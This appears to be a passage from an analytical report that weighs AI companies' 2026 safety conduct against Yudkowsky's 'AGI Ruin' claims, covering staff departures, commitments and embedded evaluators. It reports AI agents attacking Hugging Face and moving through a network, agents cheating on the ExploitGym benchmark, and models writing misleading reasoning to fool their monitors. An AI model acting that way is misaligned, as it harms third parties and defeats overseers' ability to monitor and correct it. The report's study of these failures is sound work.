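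The limits may have been practical, because three people could not have investigated everything in six days. But the investigation is not evidence that OpenAI had been careful or careless. METR has since called for broader independent investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would try to trace misbehavior to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's countermeasures address the causes. METR acknowledges that each could take weeks or months.

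Most of what anyone knows about the precautions therefore comes from OpenAI. It brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what happened, and it published embarrassing facts about itself. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from a security advisory firm, finds that OpenAI's account reveals significant gaps in monitoring and governance, and that it leaves open what standards and controls the industry should adopt.

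A more hostile review, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complains that OpenAI's technical report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. This omission is the biggest obstacle to testing the caution claim. The staff on call on 27 June knew that agents were using the board to move through the network, and they let the evaluation continue. If they considered the danger and misjudged it, they made a mistake that careful people also make, but if it never occurred to them that the agents might attack somebody, Yudkowsky's diagnosis fits them well.

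### Evidence that companies look before something goes wrong

Companies search for flaws without waiting for an accident. They test models before release, and Anthropic publishes risk reports and has admitted lapses in its testing. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out what its models could do and what safeguards they would need.

The most impressive number is Anthropic's count of 18,000 fixed security issues. If one in a thousand was as serious as the faults behind the 2026 incidents, Anthropic quietly fixed 18 serious flaws, several times the number of incidents in the table. If none was, the count is better evidence of software maintenance than of caution. We can't tell which is true without a breakdown by severity. The count also doesn't separate flaws Anthropic found unprompted from those it went looking for after July.

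Judging companies by their incidents has the opposite problem. A flaw that lets agents into someone else's servers nearly always makes the news, but one that staff find and fix before it causes harm rarely does. The public record therefore makes companies look less careful than they are, by an amount that nobody outside the companies can estimate.

OpenAI's pause of 25% of its production engineering projects is easier to interpret because it was expensive, and a company that wanted only to look careful could have chosen something cheaper. OpenAI also wrote in August that it had moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and it paused some training. But these measures responded to problems that had already occurred. The best candidate for foresight in the same period is OpenAI's decision to tighten security around Astra on suspicion alone. OpenAI announced that decision 18 days after tracing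 the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so an accident had prompted it to look harder in this case too.

### Does repair count for or against the claim?

One answer is that repairs made after the harm support Yudkowsky's claim. He never denied that people fix things after a disaster. Item 37 of *AGI Ruin* describes how scientists usually start out optimistic and turn cynical after running into enough unforeseen difficulties. He argues that anyone who can see this coming should become cynical immediately, since there will be no second try. OpenAI had the monitors in May but extended them to these tests only after the attack, which is the behavior he complained about.

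Repairs after a public scandal are also weak evidence that a company is careful. By the time OpenAI published its findings, the Alabama attorney general had sent it a subpoena and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company has a 95% chance of making broad repairs under such pressure and a careless one has an 80% chance. Seeing the repairs should then raise a reader's estimate that the company is careful from 50% to only 54%.

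The other answer is that repair counts against the claim, because companies can learn from small failures before they face a lethal one. Critics of the distinction between ordinary paranoia and security mindset have pointed to PayPal, whose founders did not expect fraud to be a problem but succeeded largely by getting good at stopping it. Christiano's reply to the 2022 list relied on the same kind of learning, and Yudkowsky partly allows for it in item 3. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and OpenAI calls it a "warning shot".

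The strength of this answer depends on the repairs. A rule that covers faults nobody has found yet prepares a company for a wider range of accidents than replacing one faulty program does. OpenAI did some of both. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It is training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. In the headings of its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI also promises a more centralized process for responding to incidents, which addresses the failure to pass on what staff saw in May.

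The most telling change is that responders to the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it, whereas the new rule makes pausing the default. Yudkowsky recommended this in the 2017 dialogue, where he argued that a dangerous system should need a person's approval to proceed, so that safety doesn't depend on someone objecting in time. OpenAI's rule still depends on somebody answering a page, and half an hour is long enough to matter, since the company's agents found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. The company says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

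*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that OpenAI is wrong to still regard the problem as "mostly prosaic", meaning a matter of better controls and procedures. The criticism is too harsh on the repairs, several of which aim to change how the models behave, not just to contain them. But it is fair about the evidence, since no independent group has shown that the new training works on models that know how to hide what they are doing.

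The caution claim is about whether companies look for flaws unprompted, so a repair to the fault that caused an accident should not count against it. A repair that also covers faults nobody has exploited yet should count against it a little, and finding a serious flaw before any accident should count a lot. The strong reading, that companies never look unprompted, is false for December 2026. Companies routinely test models before release, and OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's own standards, although no outsider had raised a problem with it. The strong reading was probably false in June 2022 too, given the boat race, but there were too few comparable incidents then to score the weak reading.

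The claim has partly held, because its weak reading, that companies usually look for a serious flaw only after an outsider or an accident has exposed it, still holds for 2026. Data breaking down Anthropic's 18,000 repairs could still change that rating. OpenAI's conduct supports the weak reading, though for a reason Yudkowsky did not anticipate. He blamed the lack of a voice of caution, but some OpenAI staff saw the warning signs more than six weeks before the attack, and the company had no reliable way to act on what they saw.

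## Safety teams, departures and dissent inside the companies

In item 43 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says key people should look for flaws in their own plans. A safety team only partly meets this standard. If one group builds the models and another looks for problems, the company has the division of labor he criticizes. A team comes closer if it wrote the plan itself and can change what the company does.

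### The teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had written the company's plan for superintelligence and intended to test the plan's methods themselves. In May 2024 both men resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Sutskever and Leike explained their departures very differently on X. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. A month later he founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".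 He moved to Anthropic to continue the same research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had left in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. OpenAI closed the team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. He left mainly because he wanted to publish freely and be independent. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

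In February 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team and called the change routine. The team's six or seven members had explained the company's mission to staff and the public. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, stayed on as chief futurist. Despite the name, the team did not do alignment research, so its closure matters much less than the end of the Superalignment team.

### Who left the other companies, and why

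Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organization, "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that he wanted to study poetry.

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew far more attention. Coxon, who was 27, had done pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and had never worked on a safety team. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the commercial pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.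 Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes another part of his thread, where he says executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit their fear in private.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, two months before they would have started to vest, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which would lose value if investors took his warning seriously. His complaint was about where the industry was heading, and he said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals.

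Three safety researchers left Google DeepMind in 2026. Alex Turner left because Google had signed a Pentagon contract that, in his view, did not restrict autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He wrote that he "couldn't stay at Google in good conscience" (Free Press Journal, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). He had sent DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, and said that policy staff left it unaddressed until Google had signed. He would otherwise have stayed a few more months. His resignation is evidence of how Google handles dissent, but it provides very little evidence about the company's alignment research.

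The other two did leave over the danger from superintelligence. Josh Engels had enjoyed his work at DeepMind but left in August for METR, turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He said that researchers still don't know how to make self-improving AI reliably safe. Bilal Chughtai, who announced his resignation on 14 September, was "extremely concerned by the default trajectory of this technology", according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). He cited the attack on Hugging Face as a glimpse of what a superintelligent system might do.

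There is much less on record about Meta and xAI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known departure, left in 2025 after a disagreement about whether language models can reach human-level intelligence, which is more a scientific question than a safety one. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, left the same year to start an investment firm that supports safety research. A lack of safety resignations at xAI would not be reassuring, because the AI Safety Index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

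### How much a resignation reveals

A count of resignations means little without the size of the team and its normal turnover, which outsiders rarely know. If 15% of technical staff normally leave each year, 30 departures in a year from safety teams with 200 members would be normal. The same number from teams with 60 members would be half the staff.

Leike's move deprived OpenAI of a leader but did not reduce the number of people working on alignment. Turner says that people who leave a top AI company often go straight to another one, usually for a large bonus. Of the people above who left over safety, only Leike is known to have moved straight to another top company. Someone who changes employers for a bonus has little reason to explain the move publicly, so the departing employees the public hears from are probably unusual.

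An example with invented numbers shows how far this can distort the picture. Of 30 people who leave a company, ten think it is reckless. Five of those ten say so publicly, while only one of the other 20, a contented former employee, makes any public statement. So 83% of the statements are critical, although only a third of the leavers thought the company was reckless. If a legal agreement then silences four of the five critics, the public hears one critic and one contented person, and the company looks much better although nothing inside it has changed.

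### Agreements not to criticize the company

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company or mention the agreements themselves. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman, the chief executive, apologized and said that OpenAI had never taken back vested shares. Within a week the company told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements.

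Public statements by people who left OpenAI before it released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements are hard to interpret, and so is their silence. Sutskever wrote his friendly farewell nine days before that release, though this doesn't show that he had signed an agreement.

Anthropic's agreements came to light soon afterwards, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to make the same kind of secret promise. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied in *Habryka’s Shortform Feed* that the company had never tied such promises to vested shares, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

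McCandlish also wrote that some of the agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. A former employee answered that his had explicitly forbidden it, though Anthropic had since released him from the whole agreement. Another, who left in June 2023, had never received such an offer. A startup founder in the thread considered both clauses standard in severance letters and pointed out that refusing would normally cost a departing employee a few weeks' or months' extra pay, whereas OpenAI's staff stood to lose what they already owned. Anthropic's version is therefore considerably less coercive, but in both cases secrecy prevents outsiders from telling a satisfied former employee from a silenced one.

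Anthropic staff could anonymously report breaches of its scaling policy. An employee explained in the thread that reports went by default to the responsible scaling officer, McCandlish, or else to Daniela Amodei on the board. She is the chief executive's sister, so readers asked where staff should take a complaint about him. The employee agreed to suggest adding another board member.

### People who moved into safety work

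Far more people have moved into safety and security work at Anthropic than have publicly left it. Fortune (2026) reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security starting in April 2026. By the end of November, it had also reassigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). More than 100 others were following, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If no one is counted twice, these groups total at least 270 people.

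The first moves began three months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have prompted them. The later ones took people away from building the next model. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) considered them as important as the pause.

These numbers come from Anthropic, however, and do not separate alignment from security. An engineer who protects a model's weights from thieves does useful work but does not look for flaws in the plan for superhuman AI. Newcomers also can't immediately replace a researcher with years of experience.

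OpenAI has gained critics as well as lost them. Christiano, who ran its language-model alignment team until 2021, now sits on its board.

### What serving staff have said

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did not resign, but the day after Coxon's post he wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the problem was not clearly on track to be solved. Hubinger used to work at MIRI, so his agreement with Yudkowsky is not independent, but his statement is still informative because he would know if Anthropic had a plan.

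New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear at a council hearing on 5 October only after the council threatened to subpoena them (Ya Libnan, *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own*, 2026). Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, did not attend. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The witnesses from OpenAI, Google and Meta all worked on policy, according to the job titles in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026).

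Menin asked all four to quantify the risk in the worst case, and none did. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, and didn't think it mattered, because none of these was remotely acceptable. She added that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Menin called the answer "flippant at best". That seems unfair to Dwyer's second point, which is a stricter rule than most companies have published.

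Coxon, Turner and Kokotajlo testified too. Coxon told the council that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. Dwyer was also asked about a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. She replied that she was not involved, did not know whether that was why they were fired, and that OpenAI has strong policies against retaliation (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). Whatever the reason, colleagues who believe the report will be more careful about what they share. One council proposal would give whistleblowers part of any fine, which might persuade more people to speak but would also give them a financial reason to make accusations.

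Seven weeks later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some wrote out misleading reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. If the sources are right about containment, OpenAI was already struggling to meet the standard Dwyer had described under oath.

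OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. The attack on Hugging Face supports the first claim, because it came from models still in internal testing. The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how many employees "many" means at companies with thousands. But current employees also argued publicly for slowing down, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

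### The verdict on item 43

Departures can show that people close to the work saw serious problems and that their employers failed to reassure them. Judging how many colleagues agree, whether a company's safety work is getting worse, or whether the people who left are right about extinction requires other evidence.

Leike's resignation is the best evidence for item 43. He was responsible for both the plan and finding its flaws, and he said he could not get the resources to do the job. But he, Coxon and Hubinger plainly have the "internal voice of caution" that Yudkowsky found missing in 2022. Coxon's explanation, that people see the danger and continue because of competitors, fits their statements better. The evidence from staff therefore leaves the caution claim at partly held. Some key people do take responsibility for finding flaws, but Leike's experience and the November accounts suggest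 that they often can't make their companies act on what they find. Anthropic's reassignments may change that if the reassigned staff get a say in whether the next model goes ahead.

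## Which public commitments were kept and which were not

In item 42 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky suggests that AI company leaders lack an inner sense of caution and would publish a plan only to look better. If so, we would expect them to break their safety promises once keeping them becomes expensive, though the list never says this. We can test this inference with a dated list of promises, as long as it includes the ones companies kept.

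### How to score a promise

To score a promise, a reader needs its exact wording, its deadline, the names of those who can verify it, and any changes the company made to the wording before the deadline. A promise is kept if the company did what it promised by the deadline, and late if it did so afterwards. It is weakened if the company rewrote it or delivered a smaller version, and broken if the deadline passed and nothing the company did fits the wording. It is unverifiable if only the company has the evidence and does not share it.

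Changes to the text matter because a company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it before it falls due. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's term for its graded sets of safeguards.) It revised the policy in October 2024 and released its first ASL-3 model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy by then set broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that Anthropic had also promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but only in a marked-up PDF and not in the main list of revisions on its website. This report marks the commitment as weakened.

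Anthropic said in October 2024 that it would set up an executive risk council and an in-house security team. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that the company later said it had built both. The commitment therefore counts as kept, but that judgment relies only on Anthropic's own statement.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge, step by step

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". People often remember this as a fifth of the company's computing power, but "to date" limits it to a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, so the pledge does not grow when the company buys more chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units by then. It would have to provide 20 units by July 2027, or five a year if it spread them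 evenly. If it used 500 units in 2026, its contribution that year would be 1% of the total.

The announcement is less clear about who would get the computing power. Its opening lines tie the 20% to the new team's effort, but further down OpenAI calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and expects many other teams to contribute. Another team's work on aligning superintelligence would therefore count toward the 20%, but work on ChatGPT's safety would not, because OpenAI described that as existing work that the new effort would add to.

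The deadline is July 2027, and only OpenAI can verify the pledge. Outsiders cannot see how it divides its chips among teams, so they have had to rely on leaks. In May 2024, just after OpenAI dissolved the team, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. It got an ordinary share of a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs between budgets. Five sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported, while another said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

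One of Kahn's sources added that nobody had told the team how OpenAI would count the 20%. It might have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the second schedule, OpenAI could have given the team little compute until July 2026 and still met the commitment.

OpenAI changed the wording in 2024, when US senators asked whether it still planned to honor the pledge. It replied that it had committed the computing power to "AI safety" over "a multi-year period", that it had always intended this for teams across the company, and that it was upholding the commitment. It did not mention superintelligence or the four-year period. Under the new wording, OpenAI could count safety work on its current products, which it had treated as separate in the original announcement.

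The commitment should be marked "weakened". It is too early to call it "broken" because the deadline has not passed and nobody outside the company can say how much of the 20% other teams have used.

Commercial pressure explains the refusals well enough, since OpenAI could use the same GPUs for products. It is a weaker explanation for why nobody defined the 20%. Writing a formula would have taken an afternoon, and a team can hardly plan four years of research without knowing when its computing power will arrive. This looks more like the neglect that Yudkowsky described, although an executive who wanted the option of providing the computing power late would also have left the terms vague.

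### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined the following year. xAI never signed. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy to get the whole model), and invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated content, public reports on models, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on society's greatest challenges.

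Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They turned 30 excerpts from the commitments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. For each company and question, they searched for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the excerpt describes, and no point if they found no such document.

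The companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Each of the 16 companies was scored on three questions, and together they earned 8 of a possible 48 points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight between them, and the other 11 companies, including Meta, got zero.

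A company that scored zero here may still have guarded its weights. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and describing defenses in detail may help a thief. The commitment on weights also covers only unreleased ones, and Meta had released those of its leading models. Wang and colleagues add that the commitment suits some signatories badly because they hardly develop models. For most companies, the fair mark on this commitment is "impossible to verify."

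The high scores need the same caution. A company that publishes some safety research but refuses its alignment team's requests for GPUs earns the same point for advancing AI safety research as a company that funds its team in full.

The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than the current industry frontier, so a company that always trailed the leader might never train a model they covered. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. The commitments had no deadline, since the companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect, and nobody had the job of monitoring compliance. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done on each commitment, for example six months after making it.

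### The Seoul frameworks and late safety reports

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and Meta published one about a week before the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and finished its framework in August. Mistral and Z.ai also signed, but neither had published a full framework as of the July 2026 AI Safety Index.

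The companies also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. This promise is harder to reconcile with later conduct, since in 2026 Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause.

Frontier companies usually publish a safety report, called a system card or model card, with each major model, but some reports have come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and published no safety report for it, saying the model was not at the frontier. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would publish reports on new models more powerful than the "current" frontier. GPT-4.1 was more powerful than the best models of July 2023, but not than the best models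 available when it was released, so whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on which date "current" refers to.

Commercial pressure, rather than neglect, could explain a short delay in publishing a report. When testers finish their write-up three weeks after the planned launch, the company can keep its promise only by holding back the product for three weeks, and a competitor may use that time. Commercial pressure is a poor explanation for a report that never appears, because publishing it after the launch would not delay the product.

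### Access before release

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give early or priority access to their models for safety research. Later that year the UK government set up a body to do the testing, now called the AI Security Institute. Early access does not necessarily mean access before release, and nobody set a date for it.

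Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes how the institute and its American counterpart then jointly tested an upgraded version, also before release. They found that jailbreaks could get the model to give answers it should have withheld, and the American institute published the finding that November. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed voluntary agreements with the American institute. Anthropic writes that the two governments have ongoing access to test its systems and that their feedback has improved its defenses.

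OpenAI has also kept its promise, which was to give the testers access but not to wait for their approval. A case from April 2026 shows the limits of that access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute tested GPT-5.5 and found a universal (general-purpose) jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own tests confirmed the repair. The institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

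In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, than outside evaluators had received before. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not robust ones. METR published the report on 19 May 2026, less than two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. xAI was not one of the four companies, although METR says xAI has given it access to models for other work.

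### Embedded evaluators: the promise and the access

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that Anthropic follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that such evaluators could check a company's claims "at the level of nuts and bolts". Altman replied that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported, but neither he nor Amodei gave a date.

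Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator was awkward. Anthropic said it would pay for the work itself. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. As with OpenAI's compute pledge, the companies can decide for themselves what counts as AI safety, which weakens the promise.

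METR, which takes no payment for assessing risks, is a more independent choice. On 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, but that Anthropic became more open during the talks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

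OpenAI announced its program on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. It signed agreements with four organizations:

- Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's training rewards models for working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. METR had proposed a broader survey.
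- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe Apollo's terms in detail.

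| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Contact with staff | As with a colleague who works on alignment risk | Employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and anything outside the agreed models, periods and questions |
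| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
| What evaluators can say about limits | May criticize redactions publicly | May explain how redactions affect their conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

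Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read internal Slack. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to quietly walk back. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

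Apollo's own announcement confirms the limits Korbak complained about, though he may hold a grudge. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the agreements and approved of the assessors, found that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main purpose of the original idea. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the program as support for its commitments under an accord it had signed at the White House. Mowshowitz says OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI's promise is therefore weakened for now, but Altman set no deadline, so later agreements could still fulfill it.

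Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. METR's team has access roughly like an employee's. It can't see customer data or privileged legal advice, but neither can many employees. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment, so METR's freedom to publish is less useful than it appears in the agreement. In December Mowshowitz judged that neither company was providing the full access it had promised, because both had intellectual property to protect.

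Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike Anthropic, however, banks do not choose their examiners. Amodei now wants a law to require embedded evaluators at frontier companies.

### Neglect or ordinary self-regulation?

Wang and colleagues describe what commonly goes wrong with voluntary rules in any industry. With no penalties and no monitoring, a company can sign and do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in a way that nobody can check. If this explains AI companies' conduct, they should mostly keep the promises that are visible and take little money or effort, and neglect the others. If their leaders instead never think about danger, it should matter much less whether anybody is watching. The ledger records how much money and effort each promise takes and who can check it.

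| Promise | Due | Who can check | Main cost | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for British testers (Anthropic and OpenAI, June 2023) | No date | The testers | Possible delay to a launch | Kept in the known cases |
| 20% of computing power secured by July 2023 (OpenAI, July 2023) | July 2027 | OpenAI | GPUs that products could use | Weakened |
| Protect unreleased weights (White House signatories, from July 2023) | No date | Each company | Security staff and slower research | Mostly impossible to verify |
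| Define ASL-4 (Anthropic, September 2023) | First ASL-3 model, May 2025 | Anyone | Staff time | Weakened |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul signatories, May 2024) | February 2025 | Anyone | Staff time | Kept by four frontier companies, late at xAI, broken by Mistral and Z.ai |
| Risk council and security team (Anthropic, October 2024) | No date | Anthropic | Salaries | Kept, by its own account |
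| Embedded evaluators (Anthropic, September 2026) | No date | The evaluators | Exposure of trade secrets | Kept, with heavy redactions |
| Embedded evaluators (OpenAI, September 2026) | No date | The evaluators | Exposure of trade secrets | Weakened |

The pattern fits ordinary self-regulation better than it fits "List of Lethalities". Frontier companies mostly published their frameworks publicly and on time, and they let governments test their models. OpenAI cut back the pledge that would have taken the most resources and that nobody else could check. The ASL-4 promise is the clearest exception, since it was public and needed few resources, and Anthropic still rewrote it. These are only eight promises, and several were included because a journalist suspected something had gone wrong, so the failure rate means little.

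The companies also fail in different ways. Anthropic tends to revise a promise before the deadline and to disclose the change somewhere. OpenAI has twice announced a broad commitment, once on computing power and once on evaluators, and later described it more narrowly. Google and Meta have promised less, and xAI less still, so counting broken promises would make all three look better than they should.

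Attributing the broken commitments to self-regulation is kinder to the companies than attributing them to neglect, but not much more reassuring. If companies mainly keep promises that are easy to keep and visible to the public, their least reliable promise will be to stop training a valuable model where outsiders can't check.

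## Has any company slowed down?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, as did Stuart Russell, who later graded the companies for the institute's AI Safety Index. The signatories wanted a pause that covered all the key developers and that outsiders could verify, imposed by governments if the companies would not agree. Yudkowsky did not sign because, he wrote in Time magazine, the signatories were asking for too little. No company paused, and within months Musk had founded a competitor, xAI.

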